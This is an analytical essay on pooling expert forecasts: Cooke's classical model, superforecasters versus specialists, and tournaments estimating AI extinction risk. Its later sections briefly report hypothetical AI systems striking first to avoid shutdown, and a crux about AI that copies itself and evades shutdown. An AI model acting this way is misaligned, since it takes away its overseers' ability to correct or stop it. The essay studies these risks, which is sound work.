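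Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of these validation studies. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested it in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* on data collected through a different procedure. Their 58 experts, in eight groups, had answered 13 questions by email about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Optimised performance weights raised the groups' median combined score from 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.60. The median calibration score was 0.36 with or without the weights, so all of the improvement came from information. For some groups, the optimised pools gave worse point estimates than the median individual. The comparison was in-sample, which should have favoured the weights, but Hemming and colleagues conclude that there is "no a-priori guarantee of improvement".

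### Whether experts differ by more than chance

Performance weights can help only if some experts are consistently better than others. Under the alternative, which Cooke and colleagues call the random expert hypothesis, differences in score come from passing influences such as fatigue, distraction or the choice of test questions.

To test the hypothesis, they randomly reassigned the answers to each seed question among the experts on the panel, so that each scrambled expert had a mix of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the hypothesis is true, the real panel should look like one of the scrambled panels. If some people are consistently good, the real panel should contain higher individual scores than the scrambled ones, because shuffling spreads those people's good answers across the panel.

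The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the scrambled panels in 42 of the 49 studies, and above their 95th percentile in 20, where chance alone would put two or three. Seven other measures, such as the best score, the worst score and the spread, gave similar results. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may hold in about a fifth of the studies, so on most panels experts do differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty.

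Cooke and colleagues also conclude that rejecting the hypothesis refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. This conclusion is too strong, because real differences in skill are necessary for weighting to work but not sufficient. Weights based on noisy estimates of skill can still do worse than equal ones. The shuffling test also does not test whether an expert who does well on the seeds will do well on the targets.

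### Critics of the validation

Robert Clemen was the first to test the method out of sample. As Colson and Cooke report, he removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies, set the weights using the rest and predicted the answer to the one left out. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) used the same technique on 40 studies. Performance weights did much worse than they had in-sample and no longer clearly beat equal weights. Combining the experts with either kind of weights beat using the single best expert. Lin and Cheng doubted whether the gain from seed questions justified the effort of writing them.

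Cooke replied that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing an answer shifts weight towards whoever got it wrong. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts do equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pool then gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head has the mirror-image effect, so the pool gives every left-out result a 32% chance, when equal weights would have given it 50%.

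The effect is real, but the example depends on the even split. Averaged over many runs of ten tosses, the leave-one-out log score (the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened) equals the average score that a pool fitted to nine tosses would get on a new toss. So leave-one-out scoring can mislead about a single study without being biased on average. However, Cooke found similar distortions in artificial examples with the classical model's own score, which is not a simple sum over questions. Cooke also points out that Lin and Cheng's in-sample figures differ greatly from those in the original studies, which suggests errors in Lin and Cheng's calculations.

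The results of the defenders' own tests also depend on how the seeds are split. In 2013, Cooke recommended using fewer than half of the seeds for training and leaving at least eight in the test set. In 2017, Colson and Cooke settled on 80% for training, partly because the resulting weights are closer to those the full study would use. Across their 33 studies, performance weights won between 19 and 26 times depending on the split, and the 80% split gave one of the two highest counts. Performance weights did better under every split, though not always significantly.

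Another complaint is that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the calibration score, they can do better by ignoring the questions. Suppose 20 seed questions have percentages as answers, none of them close to 0 or 100. An expert answers 0.1, 0.2 and 99.9 on nine of them, and 0.1, 99.8 and 99.9 on another nine. On the last two, the expert puts all three numbers just above 0 for one question and just below 100 for the other. The true answers then fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the bins, for a perfect calibration score of 1. The information score is about 3, roughly twice that of a typical expert in the Delft studies, because the lopsided ranges count as informative. An analyst would notice answers as strange as these, but milder versions would be harder to spot.

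The model's defenders answer that the full weight, including information and the cut-off, is proper asymptotically, as the number of seeds grows without limit. This offers little assurance when there are only ten seeds. Cooke also answers that the obvious replacements, such as the Brier score, are proper for each question but can favour a badly calibrated expert when added up. In his example, two forecasters give chances of rain for 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.168. The other gives chances of 5% to 45% on days when it never rains, and 55% to 95% on days when it always does. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a much better Brier score, 0.083.

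Which forecaster deserves more weight depends on the purpose. The second is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because their forecasts are always on the right side of 50%. The first is safer for uses that take the stated probabilities at face value, such as pricing insurance.

### Choosing the seeds

The method assumes that experts who do well on the seeds will do well on the targets. Hanea and Nane rank types of seeds by how plausible they make this assumption. The best are predictions from the same field as the targets that can be checked soon after the elicitation. Next come past facts from the same field that the experts do not know, and predictions from a neighbouring field. Past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. In practice, analysts mostly use the middle options, and Hanea and Nane write that researchers do not yet know how well experts can apply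 their knowledge to adjacent subjects. They recommend at least 15 seeds, more than the eight to ten that Cooke originally suggested.

The choice of seeds can determine which experts get any weight. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible subset of 13 seeds, eight of the experts got some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the method in general, not the particular pool a study produces.

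Seeds should also have the same format as the targets, which is awkward for AI risk. The classical model works with quantities, such as a number of deaths or the year of an event. "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" is a yes-or-no question, which experts answer with a single probability. Cooke's book includes a version of the model for yes-or-no questions, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seeds. They also cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, so skill at one kind of probability judgment may not carry over to another, even within a single field.

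### Seeds that share a common driver

The calibration score treats every seed as a separate piece of evidence. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out what happens when seeds are dependent. In one study of political violence, experts estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. A worldwide surge in attacks would push most of the eight true counts above an expert's medians. The score would count these as separate errors, though the expert had failed to foresee only the surge.

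Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how often their score fell below 0.05. With independent seeds, this happened about 5% of the time, as it should. With strongly dependent seeds, it happened 14% of the time with ten seeds, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. Few studies have anywhere near 100 seeds, so 68% is an extreme case. But adding dependent seeds makes the problem worse, because the test counts each one as independent evidence when it adds little new information.

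The effective number of seeds is the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. In the simulation with the 68% rejection rate, the 100 seeds carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number stays below 3.684/ρ. This correlation is between the expert's surprises, meaning where each true answer falls within the expert's own distribution. As with errors that judges share, adding more seeds cannot average out a surprise that they have in common. With a minimum correlation of 0.25, even a thousand seeds carry less information than 15 independent ones. Seeds about AI benchmarks could be correlated in this way if the same new models improve the scores on all of them.

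Calleo estimated the dependence among seeds in three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. Each study had 18 to 21 seeds, equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates shifted a good deal with the assumptions. For political violence, they ranged from 8 to 15 effective seeds out of 21. All 15 experts scored in that study had calibration scores below 0.001, and one of them received 98% of the weight. Correcting for dependence lowered that share to 85%, but nearly all of the panel still looked badly calibrated. In the oil study, one expert had received all the weight, and the correction gave 16.5% to a second.

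Dependence between seeds also weakens the evidence from cross-validation. If a worldwide surge raises the answers to both the training seeds and the test seeds, an expert who happened to guess high does well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds in the same set when splitting the seeds. The shuffling test has the same weakness, since a general tendency to guess high or low would look like consistent skill on seeds that all moved the same way.

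Correcting the scores did not improve the pooled forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score penalises every expert too much, but it over-penalises the miscalibrated ones most. Removing the optimised cut-off had a much larger effect. With the cut-off, one or two of the eight experts received nearly all the weight, and the pool's error on new questions was 94% to 101% of the error under equal weights. Without it, the weight was spread over about three or four experts, and the error was 81% to 84% of the error under equal weights.

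## Superforecasters and specialists before the AI debate

Superforecasters already have a track record when they join a panel, though usually on other subjects. The case for giving them extra weight goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists between 1987 and 2003. The predictions covered subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, many of the specialists did worse than chance. All did worse than simple statistical rules, including some that just extended the recent trend. The specialists Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many small ideas, did better than the hedgehogs, who explain everything with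 one big idea.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb reviewed the evidence on forecasters and experts in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Leech went back to Tetlock's book and found that its "dilettantes" were people with PhDs making predictions outside their own area. The book therefore doesn't show that amateurs can match experts, though people often remember it that way. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. So general training helped a lot, and specializing in a narrow field added little to it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that the study was not designed to bring out the experts' best work. It had no public winners and losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

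### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a four-year tournament among five research teams. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and graded the teams by Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

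*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. The project randomly assigned 2,246 volunteers to twelve conditions, which combined three levels of training with four ways of forecasting. People worked alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market, where they traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. After the first year, the researchers selected the five best performers from each condition. They called these 60 people, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of twelve.

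The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores run from 0 to 2. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question therefore scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
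| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Some of their advantage came from effort, as they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. A panel that answers a question about AI risk only once would not benefit from that updating.

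If the top 2% had just been lucky in the first year, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same result for two years in a row. But the project had also given these forecasters a flattering title and capable teammates. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how ordinary forecasters would have done with such a title, or how the superforecasters would have done without it.

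Two figures that Kokotajlo takes from Tetlock's later work suggest that this treatment mattered. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' scores in successive years was 0.65. With that correlation and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of the top 2% would remain in the top 2% a year later. The elite teams may account for much of the gap between 27% and 70%, so an analyst who picks top scorers and then polls them separately should expect their advantage to shrink.

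Strong forecasters would probably keep their advantage without being placed in elite teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) excluded those teams and followed 743 other forecasters. They identified the 100 best and the 100 worst after 25 questions had closed, when each person had answered only about 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. Part of that gap must come from training and teamwork, since some forecasters had both and others had neither. Still, about 15 questions per person were enough to identify people who continued to do well for two years.

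More recent figures come from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It gives 100 points for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. The superforecasters' squared error is about 30% lower than that of ordinary people. The comparison with AI systems is less certain, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones.

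### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

None of these results compares superforecasters with specialists. For that comparison, people usually cite a November 2013 *Washington Post* column in which David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to intercepts and other secrets.

The closest available evidence is an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's programme manager, and others. It covers 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The intelligence analysts had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, an error 34.7% lower.

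The two sides pooled their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, which apparently had little trading. For the volunteers, the researchers took the latest forecasts from selected people and weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. They then extremized the pooled forecast, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers chose this method from about twenty candidates after seeing the results, though they say several others came within 2% of it.

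The volunteers could lose to the analysts, roughly draw or win clearly, depending on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts. Their plain average was notably worse than the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin report in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a follow-up for the Institute for Progress, that when the volunteers also traded in a market, they did 10% better than the analysts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody has tried the weighted and extremized pool on the analysts' forecasts. Leech and Yagudin expect that it would close much of the gap, but the study's results don't isolate the effect of pooling from other differences, such as the gift cards the volunteers received or a tendency among analysts to trust secret information too much.

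The winning pool mixed a few dozen superforecasters with a much larger number of ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the project's commercial successor Good Judgment, confirm that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts. As the best substitute, they offer a result from the following year, when a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the weighted pool. Using that result means combining two comparisons from different years and different questions. They also point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column's 30% figure may come from other data, which nobody has identified.

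It is also unclear how far the analysts count as specialists. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. However, *Too soon to tell* (2019) points out that analysts chose whether to join the market, so those who joined may have been better forecasters than their colleagues.

### Other comparisons

Leech and Yagudin found few studies comparing generalists with specialists, and only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on equal terms. That study covered 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average of the experts, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The 3% difference is hard to interpret because these experts had volunteered to forecast and may have been better at it than most of their profession.

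The remaining evidence is mixed. Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths from COVID-19. But they did not put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine above 50% until mid-February 2022, although US intelligence had been warning of the risk since early December.

Ordinary intelligence reports are difficult to score for a different reason, since they seldom state probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had readers turn the wording of 41 reports into probabilities. Leech and Yagudin note that the Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader, so the method partly measures the readers' skill.

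In 2023, Leech and Yagudin put the advantage of the best forecasters over experts without forecasting training at 10% or more. A 10% advantage justifies only a modest difference in weight. If superforecasters' squared error is 10% lower than specialists' and the two groups' errors are independent, the formula for two judges gives superforecasters a weight of 0.53. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the weight is 0.57. Even the disputed 35% advantage would give weights of 0.61 and 0.76, respectively. These figures treat the whole Brier score as avoidable error. Part of it is chance that no forecaster could remove, so the real difference in skill may be larger, but nothing in this record supports ignoring the specialists.

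Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters. He is right, so the studies are weak evidence both for and against superforecasters. Hatch recommended combining forecasters and experts wherever possible.

### What the tournaments did not test

The questions in the project's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for more than 418. Forecasters saw their scores whenever a question closed. Many questions had a usable base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean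 coast guard officer, and almost everyone scored badly.

Human extinction from AI has no base rate of this kind, and forecasters will get no feedback for decades on their forecasts for 2100. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that IARPA chose tournament questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, so the results are little evidence of whether anyone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

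There is little evidence about forecasting over longer horizons. In Tetlock's study of experts, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. He wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere cites a later paper in which experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 is perfect. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who says 7.5% for events that happen 7.5% of the time gets the same score.

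Kokotajlo quotes a more encouraging result from the tournament, that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This could mean that superforecasters can forecast 200 days further ahead with similar accuracy, which would matter little for a question about 2100, or that they can forecast three times as far ahead, which would be valuable. The tournament's questions covered about a year or less, so its results cannot show which interpretation is right.

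Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives several reasons to doubt that forecasting skill carries over to AI. People who forecast short-run questions learn that things change more slowly than they expect, and this lesson could mislead them over decades. Forecasters may also have adapted to a period of relative technological stagnation. Those who ignore rare disasters can score well over a short period, as they would on yearly questions about an AI catastrophe. If the chance of a terrible pandemic is 2% a year, there is a 92% chance that none will occur during a four-year tournament.

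Sempere also notes that groups of good forecasters disagree about AI. Samotsvety expects more transformative change than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for its survey of existential risks. Anyone who decides to weight superforecasters therefore still has to choose which ones to ask, and that choice affects the estimate.

The main reply is that the tournament rewarded general skills. Good forecasters look for comparable cases, consider several explanations and change their minds when the evidence changes. Kokotajlo argues that these are ways of finding the truth about anything, "rather than cheap hacks" for geopolitics. The data give this some support. When Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted questions by region, format and duration, people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation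 in each case.

But all of those questions came from the same tournament, and even the longest closed within 14 months. The correlations show that skill carries over from Latin America to the eurozone, but those subjects are much more alike than either is to machine learning. Someone who is excellent at weighing evidence may still choose the wrong comparison for an AI system because they do not know how such systems work. Kokotajlo accepts that the research does not directly test forecasts about advanced AI.

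Leech and Yagudin suspect that technical knowledge matters more in machine learning than in politics, because predicting what AI systems will do next requires understanding how they improve with scale. They were 40% confident that it might be better to look beyond generalists to competent machine-learning professionals who are keen to forecast, and then select the best of them by performance. The disease study, in which experts with forecasting experience did best, comes closest to testing this idea, though its questions were about epidemics.

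## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its 2023 follow-up

The earlier comparisons of superforecasters with specialists did not cover AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute included it in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post by Hadshar and the institute reverses these two numbers, but it also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the reversal must be a mistake.

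To find experts, the organizers wrote to university departments, company research labs and groups working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The final 80 included 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. So the tournament's expert estimates of AI risk come from about 30 people. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters came from the Good Judgment Project's tournaments.

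Participants first forecast alone and then debated in teams. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments only in the later stages. Each team wrote up its main arguments for high and low estimates, and the organizers gave prizes for good explanations. Some of the 59 questions were about the next few years. On questions about dates after 2030, the organizers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

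### What the two groups expected

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the experts' median estimate of the risk from all causes at 20% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. Hadshar gives the medians for AI alone.

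| Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, but the smallest estimates may not mean much. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the organizers asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave different examples. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public, but nobody has tested how much the format would change their answers.

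The nuclear specialists also gave a higher median estimate for extinction through nuclear war by 2100, at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The gap is much wider for AI in percentage points (2.6 points against 0.5), but the ratio is almost the same. Any explanation that depends on something peculiar to AI therefore has to account for the nuclear gap too.

Opinions also varied a good deal within each group. The five AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, so at least three of the 29 AI experts were below the superforecasters' median. The 16 superforecasters who did best at the same task had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all 88. At the high end, one participant later reported having answered 22%. The AI experts' median is rather unstable because there were so few of them, and among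 the 21 who also answered a survey after the tournament it was 2%, not 3%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute write that the organizers had expected debate to bring participants to similar probabilities, but participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most.

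### Pooling the two medians

Because the groups did not converge, the answer depends largely on how an analyst weights them. The table pools the two medians for extinction from AI by 2100.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts only | 3% | 3% |
| 3:1 in favour of AI experts | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Equal | 1.69% | 1.1% |
| 3:1 in favour of superforecasters | 1.0% | 0.64% |
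| Superforecasters only | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Changing the weights from 3:1 in favor of one group to 3:1 in favor of the other changes the arithmetic mean by a factor of 2.3 and the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 2.8. Even with equal weights, the two means differ by a factor of 1.6. An analyst who gives each group at least a quarter of the weight can still report anything from 0.64% to 2.3%, depending on the exact weights and which mean they use.

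Equal weights for the two groups are also different from equal weights for the people in them. The extinction question had answers from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, so one vote each would give superforecasters three quarters of the total weight. That is the 3:1 row, though nobody decided that superforecasters deserved it. It follows from how many people of each kind the organizers recruited. (The table pools medians. A mean of all 117 individual answers would probably be higher.)

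For some decisions the weights make little difference. The superforecasters rated extinction from AI 5.1 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and for the two sets of specialists the ratio was 5.5. Any weighted arithmetic mean that uses the same weights for both risks gives a ratio between those two. The groups' priorities were also similar. Hadshar reports surveys before and after the tournament in which participants divided up an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the later survey superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion.

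The weights matter more when a government compares the cost of prevention with the expected harm. A programme that is worth its cost only if the risk exceeds 1.5% would pass if the two groups' estimates were averaged with equal weight (arithmetic mean), but fail if superforecasters counted three times as much as experts.

### Why the groups might disagree

One explanation is selection. People who worry about AI are more likely to make a career of AI safety and to spend months on a tournament about extinction. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped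 out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual even among the experts who signed up.

Selection probably explains part of the gap, but the AI experts' estimates were not extreme for their field. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, though that survey covered a broader outcome and had its own self-selection problem. Selection also does not show which group is wrong, since some of the experts may have become worried by studying the subject.

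Another possibility is that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same hype that had ended in disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see the case against that. A participant on the other side complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their arguments.

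The survey after the tournament partly tested whether superforecasters gave low estimates mainly because they did not expect advanced AI this century. If so, the gap between them and the AI experts should close once everybody assumes that it arrives. Participants estimated the chance of extinction given artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour. On this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for AI experts.

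Superforecasters expected AGI later, but most of the disagreement about risk this century remains after allowing for that. They may have expected it very late. Their median forecasts were a 1% risk if AGI arrives by 2070 and a 0.225% risk overall. Anyone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, since 1% of 22.5% is 0.225%. This is only a rough guide, because the two medians need not come from the same person.

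The groups may also have started from different assumptions about what needs proving. In Hadshar's summary of the team write-ups, many arguments for low estimates concern logistics. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in tribes without outside contact, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others expected people to fight back or to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Arguments for high estimates included engineered pathogens, AI systems that strike first to avoid being shut down, and systems that use up resources people need to live. Some forecasters answered the logistical objection by saying that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has yet thought of. People who think superior intelligence is dangerous in itself don't need a specific route to extinction, but those who want to see a plausible one will give that answer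 little weight.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation: people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they are less likely to be embarrassed by being scored. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The first finding is weak evidence, because anyone who expects the danger to come late would forecast that way. The second is harder to explain without some bias. But superforecasters will not face embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 either, so this explanation is not a reason to discount only one side.

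Participants also criticized the quality of the debate. One recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. McCluskey thought the organizers should have focused the persuasion on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading it over 59. By the time superforecasters and experts met, months had passed and posting on the forum was no longer required. These complaints help explain why views didn't converge, but they explain less well why the medians were so far apart initially, since a few absurd answers hardly move a median.

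Finally, some of the numbers may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay near a figure one has just seen. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The list might have kept the experts' answers near 5%, but the superforecasters had the same list and ended up far below that.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether more time and better conversation would help. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They mention the blogger Scott Alexander's suspicion that many XPT participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months spent mostly on other questions was too short to absorb them.

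The organizers recruited eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group was eleven AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. The search for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Because the organizers chose people for their views, the gap between the groups does not show how far apart the two professions are.

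Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists in three group sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each summarized the other's position. The target question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included both extinction and a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

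| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

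Because the gap is so wide, the pooling rule matters even more here than it did in the XPT. With equal weight on the final medians, the arithmetic mean is 10.1%, but the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The sceptics also differed widely among themselves. Their highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, although none exceeded 2%.

Participants also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group. The sceptics considered this more likely than extinction or permanent collapse, but the two groups were still far apart, so their dispute is about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

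Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which they count as moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply misunderstood each other. "Moderate" seems right, because the concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics, and people selected for a firm opinion may be harder to persuade than their colleagues. Still, 80 hours is far more than most surveys of AI risk require, and the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

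### The search for questions that would settle it

Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study meant events, mostly before 2030, whose outcome would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe if the event happened.

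One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues report that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. The economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

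The 5% figure is easy to misread, because an expected gap is hard to shrink even with a very informative question. Suppose a concerned person says 25%, a sceptic says 1%, and both think some warning event has a 5% chance of happening. The sceptic will go up to 16.2% if it happens and down to 0.2% if it doesn't, while the concerned person will stay at 25% either way. The event would cut the gap from 24 points to 8.8, and its absence would widen it to 24.8, so the expected gap is still 24 points.

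In general, if two people's conditional forecasts are consistent with their present ones, they agree on how likely the event is, and the same person's estimate stays higher whatever happens, the expected gap between them cannot change. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point in its summary of the project, which is that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already. The small figure therefore means that participants did not, on average, expect events before 2030 to bring the groups much closer together, though events still could.

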